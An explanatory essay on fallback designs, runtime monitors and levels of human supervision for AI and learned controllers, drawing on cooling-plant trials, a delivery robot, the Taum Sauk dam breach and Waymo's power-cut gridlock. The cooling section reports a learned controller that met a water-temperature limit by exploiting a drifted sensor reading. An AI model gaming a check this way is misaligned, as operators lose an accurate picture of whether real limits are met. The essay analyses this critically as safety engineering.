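With a single threshold of 30°C, the advanced controller would regain control as soon as the backup had cooled the room to 29.9°C. If the fault was still there, the room would be back at 30°C within seconds and close to 35°C before the backup had started again, and this cycle could repeat for hours.

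The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets a lower threshold for returning control than for taking it away. If control returns only at 26°C, noise in the readings can't cause a switch. But hysteresis only slows the cycle when the fault persists, since a faulty controller would take the room from 26°C back to 30°C in two minutes. The plant also needs a minimum time on the backup and a rule that a person must approve the return after repeated switches, such as a second one in a day.

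In the traditional Simplex design, the backup controller never returns control to the advanced controller, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The paper proposes retraining the advanced controller after it fails and then returning control to it. Retraining could help if the controller had learned something wrong, but a faulty sensor needs repair.

Switching to the backup controller can also disturb the machine. If the advanced controller is running the fans at 40% and the backup would run them at 90%, a gradual change is easier on the equipment. At 25 percentage points a minute, that change takes two minutes, which the engineers have to allow for when they set the starting time.

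Two other designs avoid a sudden switch. A safety filter changes the advanced controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine within its limits. Blending takes a weighted average of the two controllers' commands and gives the backup more weight as the machine nears a limit. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that both have serious drawbacks. A filter can turn on and off rapidly near a limit, which wears out the actuators, and its calculation may not finish in time. Blended commands can cancel each other out, so that if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the machine drives into the post.

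### A delivery robot on a pavement

Jäger and colleagues tested a Simplex design on a wheeled parcel-delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. It had two ordinary path-following controllers as backups. One could recover from more situations, and the other drove faster and usually recovered sooner. Before the tests, they calculated the states from which each backup could recover on straight and curved paths, which took a laptop about 100 minutes per backup. The monitor then only had to look up these results 20 times a second. To prevent endless switching, it could change from one backup to the other only if that shortened the recovery, and it returned control to the main controller only when the robot was close to its path.

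In simulation, the researchers reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds. When the simulation used the same simplified equations as the safe-state calculation, the monitor only needed to look one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead. The largest deviation in 4,000 runs was 0.98 metres. Results differed in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and on the real robot. The totals below combine results across three circular paths and different choices of backup.

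| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest deviation on a simulated circle with wheel slip | Largest deviation on the real robot | Times a backup took over on the real robot | Violations of the 1-metre limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

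The mathematical guarantee applied only to the equations, which left out the real robot's wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. The researchers chose a longer look-ahead by experiment, so the evidence for the real robot's safety comes from those tests rather than the proof. With no violations in 70 takeovers, the true violation rate could still be about 4%, or higher if takeovers on the same circle tend to have similar outcomes. All three violations at 0.5 seconds happened when the robot had both backups available, and the researchers traced them to switches straight to the faster one. The second backup was meant to improve performance but made the robot less safe in these cases.

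In a final test on an urban track, the advanced controller was a neural network trained to copy a human driver. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path in three runs, and no takeover lasted much over a second. But the monitor used a 0.6-second lookahead, and only 0.75 seconds had kept the robot within the limit in every earlier test. The experiment also injected the fault into the steering commands, so it did not test a false position reading, which would have given wrong input to the monitor and both backups as well as the neural network.

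### Learned control of cooling plants

Data centre cooling is the best-documented case of a learned controller running real equipment with a fallback. In 2018 Google let a learned system directly control the cooling in several of its data centres, after two years of only making recommendations to the operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it worked. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the chosen action against the operators' safety limits, and the data centre's local control system then checked the action against its own limits. If the AI broke a limit, the plant switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could return to the ordinary rules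 at any time.

Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than the plants allowed, accepting smaller savings. Google still reported savings of about 30% after nine months, compared with the plants' earlier performance.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes in more detail a later version, which Google, DeepMind and the equipment company Trane tested on a university campus and in a mixed-use building. The AI and Trane's ordinary rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. This comparison is fairer than one with past performance because both controllers ran in similar weather.

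The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. It could guarantee that it met the limits on its actions, but had to predict whether the readings would stay within theirs. Ten neural networks made each prediction, and the AI rejected an action if their average plus one standard deviation crossed a limit. For example, if the water could be no warmer than 45°F, the AI would accept an action with a predicted temperature of 44°F and a standard deviation of 0.6°F, but reject it if the standard deviation were 1.2°F. Another rule prevented each chiller, the machine that cools the water, from turning on and off more than once every two hours.

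Luo and colleagues found missing sensor data, physically impossible values, sudden jumps, stuck readings, and units that didn't match those in the limits. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, and the software filled short gaps with recent values. Engineers found other faults only by watching the AI closely or noticing that the plant had rejected it.

Some temperature sensors had also drifted. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the water supply, where the limit was 45°F. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor read exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful skill, and it did save energy, but it is safe only if the main sensor is accurate. If that sensor was reading 2°F too low, the water was actually at 47°F. And if a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water 2°F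 over the limit until the AI adjusted.

The plant ran on Trane's rules by default, and an operator had to turn a switch to let the AI take over. Control returned to the rules automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. The second case occurred because some limits contradicted each other. Google or Trane could also return control to the rules manually if the AI's recommendations worried them. Trane then had to turn the switch again before the AI could resume, which prevented rapid switching back and forth.

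The AI saved less energy when the weather was hot and demand was high, probably because the equipment was already running near its maximum. This suggests that the cooling plant whose operating envelope ends at 38°C would sacrifice little of the energy savings by switching to ordinary rules on the hottest days. However, the tests took place between the warm and cold seasons, so they provide little evidence of how the AI would have performed in extreme heat.

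### Cooling since 2025

The strongest recent evidence comes from a commercial data centre in China. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on the centre's past records and then let it control the fans and water valves of the air-cooling units. In 2,000 hours of experiments, it used 14–21% less cooling energy and broke no safety or operating limit. That is a good result for a plant in service, but 2,000 hours is only 83 days. By the rule of three, the controller could still break a limit about once a month on average.

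Others have kept more of the work in simulation. Meta trained its controller in a simulator because learning on the real plant risked unsafe temperatures (*Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization*, 2024). In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), Zhang, Yan and colleagues built a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with sensor data from a real data centre. Their design tests each proposed action in the twin, changes unsafe actions to the nearest safe one, and lets an expert choose a conservative backup instead. In the twin, the design used up to 4.09% less energy than ordinary rules, but the researchers did not measure this saving in the building. A twin updated from a drifting thermometer may also drift, and its safety checks would then pass actions that are wrong for the real room.

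Learned controllers are still far from routine in cooling systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the tests with Trane as two live experiments, not a lasting rollout, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the algorithms. The share of operators who trusted AI to make decisions also fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024, according to an industry survey cited in the DCVerse study.

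### Controllers that adapt

Sometimes a controller can adjust to a change instead of giving up control. *SoK*, a review of fault tolerance (Bulusu, 2025), gives the example of a drone that picks up a payload. The extra weight changes how the drone responds to its motors, and it can become unstable if the software keeps its old settings. A simple backup tuned for an empty drone could have the same problem, and the drone cannot safely stop its motors in flight.

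An adaptive controller compares the drone's measured motion with the motion its model predicts, and adjusts its commands to cancel the difference. One well-developed method, L1 adaptive control, separates estimating the change from correcting for it. *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) reports that the method has flown on a 5.5%-scale NASA model of a transport aircraft and on a Learjet.

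Older adaptive methods often guarantee stability only if engineers know the mathematical form of the possible changes and can set a fixed limit on the disturbances. Wind gusts and a neural network's errors may satisfy neither condition. Gahlawat and colleagues extend the L1 method to random disturbances with no fixed maximum. They guarantee a limit on how far the probability distribution of the real machine's positions and speeds can be, at any moment, from that of the model used for planning. Engineers know this limit in advance, so they can plan a route with enough room around obstacles.

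The simplest such distance is the average amount by which one set of outcomes has to shift to match the other. If the average shift in a drone's position is at most 0.1 metres, no more than 5% of flights can be shifted by 2 metres or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. This bound is useful for planning, but it still allows a rare large error. It also requires a model of the undisturbed machine and a controller that works on that model.

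Adaptive control is best suited to changes in the machine, such as a payload, a worn motor or a lost fan. It is a poor response to a false reading, because the controller may adjust to a change that hasn't happened. A drone could use adaptive control for weight changes up to a tested limit, and a separate monitor and backup beyond that limit or whenever its sensors disagree.

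## Deciding how much human supervision is needed

Some faults never trigger a fallback, and some fallbacks fail. Anyone who deploys an AI controller therefore has to decide whether a person should attend the machine, monitor it remotely or leave it to run alone. A fault does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed, and a first estimate of the damage is

loss = harm per hour × hours until someone notices × number of machines affected

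Suppose a wrong temperature reading makes a cooling plant waste $200 of electricity an hour. If a technician notices in 15 minutes, the loss is $50. If the fault starts at 8 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 8 a.m. on Monday, it runs for 60 hours and wastes $12,000. If 40 sites have the same fault that weekend, the loss is $480,000.

We can compare these figures with the cost of supervision. Suppose someone charges $2,400 to watch over the weekend, and the fault occurs one weekend in 20. Watching a single site saves about $600 per weekend on average, so it isn't worth the money. If the same person can watch all 40 sites, the average saving is about $23,900. The average would be the same if the sites failed independently, with about two failing in a typical weekend. But a shared fault puts all the losses in one weekend and leaves one person to fix 40 sites at once.

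The formula assumes that harm accumulates at a steady rate. When a sensor drifts, the rate usually rises, and if it rises in proportion to time, doubling the delay quadruples the loss. Other losses stay near zero until the machine crosses a threshold, and then they jump. For example, pumping too much water into a reservoir does very little harm until the water goes over the top of the dam.

### The Taum Sauk reservoir

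Taum Sauk is a hydroelectric plant in Missouri that pumps water up to a mountaintop reservoir at night and generates electricity when it flows back down. Early on 14 December 2005, the pumps overfilled the reservoir. The overflow washed away the rock beneath the wall on top of the dam, the dam broke, and more than five billion litres of water escaped in about 25 minutes. The flood destroyed a park superintendent's home and, according to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, injured five people.

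Ordinary programmable controllers ran the plant's pumps, and operators started and stopped the pumps from a distant control centre. The plant had no AI. The main account is the *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates hydroelectric dams in the United States.

The reservoir had no spillway, so its safety depended on the level sensors. These sat in plastic pipes near the bottom and measured the pressure of the water above them. In 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir with a plastic membrane and, to avoid piercing it with bolts, did not anchor the new sensor pipes firmly to the dam. The pipes later came loose and bowed sideways, which lifted the sensors. A sensor lifted four feet has four feet less water above it, so it reports a level four feet too low.

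AmerenUE had plenty of warning. On 25 September, workers at the reservoir saw wind-driven waves going over the wall and phoned the control centre, which ran the turbines to lower the water. In early October, employees found the loose pipes and realised that the readings would be too low. The company lowered the automatic pump shut-off by two feet and planned a repair, but it had trouble scheduling a diver and put the work off until spring. The sensors kept moving, and by 14 December the error was about four feet, more than the two-foot correction could offset.

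Two backup probes were supposed to stop the pumps when water touched them. The table gives the heights relative to the lowest point of the wall.

| Level | Height |
|---|---|
| Displayed level when the last pump stopped | 3.3 feet below |
| Automatic shut-off for the last pump | 3 feet below |
| Lower backup probe | 5 inches above |
| Upper backup probe | 8 inches above |
| Estimated true water level | About 8 inches above |

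Both probes were too high to prevent an overflow. After some false shutdowns, an engineering contractor had also changed the software so that both probes had to stay wet for 60 seconds before the pumps would stop. The water probably covered the lower probe but either never reached the upper one or covered it for less than 60 seconds.

A human operator was supervising the pumps, but this did not prevent the breach. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), an independent panel's report, found that the operator stopped the last pump by hand at 5:15 a.m., just before the automatic shut-off would have. The operator was following instructions and relied on the same false reading as the software. By then the dam was already breaking. The operator logged abnormal readings at 5:38, when the reservoir was almost empty.

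Better use of the existing data could have revealed the error the day before. A pressure gauge in the power station also indicated the reservoir's level when the pumps were off. At 5:50 a.m. on 13 December, it read 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors, according to Hendron and colleagues. Late that evening, the displayed level rose by only about a foot in 20 minutes with both pumps running, when it should have risen by about three. The system recorded these figures but had no alarm for an implausible rate of rise.

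The threshold left very little time. Near the top, a single pump raised the water by a foot in 14 to 18 minutes, so the last 8 inches took roughly 10 to 13 minutes. The dam safety association puts the overflow at six or seven minutes. On either estimate, stopping the pump 15 minutes earlier would have kept the water below the top of the wall. The damage from crossing the threshold also depended on how the dam was built. Hendron and colleagues note that pumps once overtopped Cabin Creek, a Colorado dam of the same period, and it did not fail. Its builders had compacted the rock throughout and given the outer face a gentler slope.

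Nobody was on site at night to make sure the reservoir did not overfill, according to the Southeast Missourian. The September overflow suggests that someone on site could have helped, but the workers that day arrived in daylight and saw waves, and the turbines started perhaps half an hour later. That delay would have been too long in December, so an attendant would have had to check the water against the marks on the liner before it reached the top. Having someone there for the last hour of each night's pumping, from the discovery of the loose pipes to the disaster, would have taken about 70 hours of work. Water Power Magazine quotes staff of Missouri's utility regulator calling the breach "entirely avoidable" because AmerenUE had known for over two months that the sensors were unreliable.

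### The San Francisco power cut

At Taum Sauk, one operator supervised one reservoir. But when a company runs hundreds of similar machines, a single event can cause many of them to require human intervention at the same time.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog that delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

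The cars' sensors were working and the lights really were out, so asking for help was a sensible response for any one car. But the power cut put many cars into the same unusual situation, which overloaded the staff who were supposed to help them. It also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have been unable to reach the staff.

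A rough calculation shows how quickly a backlog can form. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. If each car needs help once an hour and each request takes a minute, 50 agents are busy on average, and the other 20 can absorb ordinary fluctuations. But if 1,000 cars in one city stop at the same moment, all 70 agents together need about 14 minutes to answer each car once, and a car may need help again at the next dark junction.

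The order of the answers can matter too. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote system treats every car as independent.

Waymo mainly blames the gridlock on the scale of the power cut and the number of disabled lights, and human drivers also contributed to the jams. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that it appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Both explanations are plausible. Managers cannot prevent a power cut, but they can reduce the number of cars on the road before the requests pile up.

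A second shared failure followed on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt, but some cars ran out of power and needed towing. Remote staff cannot recharge a car, so a fleet also needs people who can reach the vehicles. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the city's mayor then asked for statewide standards for driverless cars in emergencies and at major events. Suspending the service before a storm, as Waymo did in San Francisco in November, reduces the number of affected machines in the damage formula and works even if the remote staff are overwhelmed.

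### Handing control to a person

Many designs rely on a person to take over when the controller can't handle a situation. That person may then have only seconds to understand it, using the same faulty readings that caused the controller to fail.

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. Its flight software, which did not use AI, detected that the speed readings were inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected as designed. According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigator, the false readings lasted less than a minute. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228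 people on board.

The crew did not use their procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was essentially to hold a set angle and engine power. The BEA found that the co-pilots had not practised it at high altitude. The stall warning was also confusing. When the measured speed fell very low, the software treated the readings used for the warning as invalid and silenced it. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back.

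Other crews had lost their airspeed readings at high altitude and kept control, so a sudden handover to the pilots does not always fail. It is a poor final safeguard, however, because pilots get the least practice at the task the automation leaves to them. More training and a clear display of which readings to trust would help, but pilots would still need time to work out what has happened.

Drivers also need time to take over. In a simulator experiment with 26 drivers, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when the car asked them to in non-emergency conditions. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. People can respond faster when they see danger, but they have to understand the traffic as well as take hold of the wheel.

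Attention also fades when nothing happens. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people watched a pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A supervisor who watches a reliable controller has a similar job, with even fewer events to report. Drivers are legally responsible for watching the road when they use Tesla's driver-assistance software, yet crashes have occurred in glare and fog.

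Remote supervision adds a communication delay, but this is usually the smaller problem. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A car at 40 mph travels 2.7 metres during the shorter delay and 4.5 metres during the longer one. Waymo's agents only give advice, which the software can reject, so these delays matter much less than they would if the agents steered the cars. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), delays varied across companies, which appear to set their own safety limits for them.

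### How many machines one person can supervise

The answer depends on how often the machines need help and how long each request takes. If a machine runs for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes two minutes, one person can serve at most

(20 + 2) / 2 = 11 machines

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the requests never overlap and that the person never rests. If all 11 machines ask for help together, the last one waits 20 minutes before anyone starts on it. If harm follows five minutes after a request, the person can finish helping only two machines in time. Shared failures therefore need a separate calculation, in which the time to harm replaces the time between requests:

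machines per person = time to harm / time per request, rounded down

Recent research supports having one operator supervise several vehicles, within limits. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways for remote operators to guide automated vehicles past road works. The operators were more satisfied handling two requests at once than one, perhaps because a single request left them idle. The researchers concluded that the limit depends more on how long a vehicle can safely wait and how many missed requests are acceptable. But their operators were "alert and refreshed", so the study provides little evidence of how operators would perform six hours into a night shift.

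*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) divides the work between a fleet manager, who watches many vehicles for problems, and remote operators, who each help one vehicle at a time. A field operator goes to the vehicle if remote help fails. One person can in theory do the first two jobs, but a fleet manager who starts helping one vehicle stops watching the others. A small team should therefore keep at least one person free to watch the rest of the fleet during an emergency.

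Waymo has about 43 vehicles per agent, but the agents respond to cars' requests for information rather than monitoring the cars continuously, so the ratio doesn't measure how many vehicles a person can watch. This arrangement works well if the car can detect the problem. A sensor reading that is wrong but looks normal triggers no request, so no agent checks it. Adding agents would shorten the queue after a power cut but wouldn't help with this kind of fault.

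Software could help staff find such cars. *FleetAgent* (2026) uses short messages from the vehicles to pick out those that probably need attention and explain what they are about to do. This is a promising way for a few people to supervise a large fleet. But if a message repeats the car's false estimate, the software may make the same error. Comparing the message with an independent source, such as reports from other cars on the same street, would be safer.

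Regulators have also started to examine remote supervision. After the power cut, Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that remote assistance needs regulation. In February 2026, US senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies about their remote assistance. His office argues that a car with nobody at the wheel needs much stricter safeguards for remote help than one with a safety driver. This is reasonable if the safety driver can respond before harm occurs.

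### Waymo's safety record

The best argument against demanding more supervision is that driverless cars already seem to crash much less often than human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

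Independent evidence supports this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The average may not hold in every city, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception.

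On crashes alone, the lower average crash rate of Waymo's cars is a strong reason to let them operate, because the benefit is large enough to outweigh many shared failures. The cars drove about four million miles a week in early 2026, or 208 million a year. At the IIHS rates, they would have about 580 fewer crashes a year than human drivers over the same distance. A shared failure once every ten years would have to cause about 5,800 crashes, more than one per car in the fleet, to cancel that benefit.

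Waymo's driving record is a limited guide to how much supervision its cars need. The cars had support from remote staff, so the record doesn't show how they would perform without it. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that there are "a lot of human components behind the scenes". He also warned that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles in the record come from versions no longer on the road.

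Crash rates also leave out some of the harm from shared failures. A hundred stationary cars could block a fire engine without causing a crash. Nobody was hurt when three Waymo cars entered the same freeway construction zone in November, but California called the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three human drivers might also have made that mistake, but cars with the same software are especially likely to repeat it.

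Self-driving cars encounter very few citywide emergencies, even over hundreds of millions of miles. If they got through three without delaying an ambulance, that would be weak evidence about how they would handle the next one, and more miles on ordinary days would add little to that evidence. Taum Sauk had run for 42 years before its dam broke, but its new level sensors had been in service for only the last 13 months.

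When crossing a threshold can cause severe damage, a rare accident can outweigh a controller's routine savings. If a controller saves a plant $100,000 a year but has a 1% annual chance of causing a $50 million flood, floods cost an average of $500,000 a year. The controller still has a 90% chance of running for its first ten years without a flood, so its record will probably look excellent for that whole period.

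### Choosing the level of supervision

Time is the first thing to compare. A person can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm

If an alarm takes one minute to sound, a remote operator needs four minutes to respond and ten to diagnose the fault, and a technician needs 15 minutes to reach the site, the total response time is 30 minutes. If harm can occur within 20 minutes, the technician must already be on site or the machine needs an automatic fallback. If several machines can fail together, the total must also include time spent waiting for staff.

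The safety margin should be larger when the possible harm is harder to reverse. Responding ten minutes late at a cooling plant may waste some electricity, but the same delay at a reservoir can destroy the dam. Where harm would be irreversible, the equipment also needs an automatic cut-off with its own sensor, because a supervisor may trust a false reading.

Supervision should increase when circumstances change. A site that normally runs unattended may need someone present after a software update, during a storm, or after a sensor is found loose, until it is repaired and checked. The supervisor needs a second source of information, regular practice with failures, and authority to stop the machine without asking whether the lost production is worth it.

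The table is a starting point for these decisions. It assumes that the machine has already passed its tests and has a working fallback.

| Time to harm | Can the harm be undone? | Machines that could fail together | Supervision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | No | Any number | Human takeover is too slow, so the automatic fallback has to be enough. Otherwise, keep people out of reach. | Amazon's falling drones |
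| Minutes | No | One or a few | Attended, with a trained person at the controls and an independent cut-off | Filling a distillation tower |
| Minutes | Mostly | One or a few | Remotely monitored, if staff can respond in time | A delivery robot stopped on a pavement |
| Minutes | Partly | Many | Remotely monitored, with enough staff for a shared failure, crews nearby and a way to withdraw the fleet | Driverless taxis in a power cut |
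| Hours | No | One or more | Remotely monitored, with an independent cut-off; attended near the threshold or while a sensor is in doubt | A reservoir with no spillway |
| Hours or days | Yes | One | Unattended between regular checks, with an alarm that reaches someone | A cooling plant that wastes electricity |
| Hours or days | Yes | Many | Unattended on site, with central monitoring and software updates at a few sites first | Forty cooling plants with the same controller |
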